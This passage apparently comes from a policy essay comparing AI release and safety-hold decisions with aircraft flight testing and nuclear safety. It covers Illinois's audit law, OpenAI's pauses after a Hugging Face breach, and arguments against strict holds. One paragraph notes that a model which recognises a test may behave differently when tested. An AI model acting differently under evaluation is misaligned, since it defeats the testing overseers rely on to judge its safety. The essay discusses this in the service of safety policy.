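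Illinois's law could fill part of this gap. It will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could therefore ask whether a company had followed its published stopping rule. But the audit requirement starts only in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

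An annual audit is also different from an accident investigation. The NTSB examined one crash, interviewed the people involved and published a transcript of the cockpit recording. The closest equivalent for AI is METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face breach, which depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Aircraft limits rest on physics that engineers can measure. Gulfstream had the wrong stall angle, but its own flight data contained the right one. Even at Chernobyl, where the designers' documents described the void coefficient as negative, calculation could have corrected the error. Later studies put the coefficient at −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of steam for fresh fuel, and between +2.0 and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ once the reactor had reached its normal pattern of refuelling.

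No similar calculation shows when an AI model becomes too dangerous to release. OpenAI defines Critical in words and relied partly on expert judgement to decide that Astra might qualify. It also acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. This is a reason for wide safety margins, but it also makes any particular margin harder to defend against someone who wants to launch.

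A build-up approach is less reassuring for AI than for aircraft because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, whereas a wing stalls at the same angle whether or not engineers are recording it. Each successful step might show only that the model behaves well when its situation looks like a test.

AI companies have the advantage that they can withdraw a model from their own servers if something goes wrong. This justifies accepting some uncertainty about faults that cause little harm before anyone notices them. It does not apply to models whose weights, the numbers that determine how they work, anyone can download. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate. Withdrawing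 a model also cannot undo an attack it has already carried out.

The deadlines also differ. Gulfstream could have asked the FAA for an extension, but an AI laboratory's deadline comes from its competitors, and nobody can extend it. A law that applied to all the laboratories could have a similar effect to an extension. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Such a law would still not bind developers in other countries.

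Much of the evidence about AI testing comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed staff. OpenAI has said that decisions about the technology should rest on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". Under OpenAI's November agreements, however, Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Evidence that a deadline had influenced a decision might well come from conversations with employees.

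### The case against stricter holds

Holds delay work, including safety research. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped many of the research tasks in which its models could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that a significant number were still paused in mid-August and that the company was giving priority to moving safety and alignment work into secure environments. That work needed the same tools as other research, so a broad pause could also delay the people investigating what had gone wrong.

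Some faults appear only when people use a system, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. A rule against any use until every test was satisfactory would not have prevented that model's failures, because the tests did not cover them. Robinson criticises OpenAI for relying on use to reveal faults. He says this approach, which Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* likens to trial and error, reacts to problems after they emerge. His objection is strongest for irreversible failures. For small, recoverable ones, careful use with a small group is close to what test pilots call build-up.

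Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposes a general slowdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that laboratories whose experiments had become unsafe should shut down, and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they could face. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so Huang has an interest in training continuing. Still, liability would make a company bear more of the cost of an accident, which would change how it weighs going ahead. thezvi accepts that some expected damage during training is tolerable if a laboratory could pay for it and did. He does not extend this to unlimited damage, for which no company could compensate everyone affected.

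Strict holds may also discourage people from reporting surprises. If every odd result stopped work for a month, engineers under pressure would have a strong reason to call such results normal. A short hold that a small team can end once it has an answer would probably lead engineers to report more problems.

A long pause can achieve little if nobody decides what to investigate during it. Gulfstream's break in engine-out takeoffs after the G650's second roll was longer than either of OpenAI's broad training pauses, but the team did not use it to check whether the wing had stalled. Asking at what angle of attack the roll began, and whether the wing could have stalled at that angle, would have been more useful than extending the break by a month.
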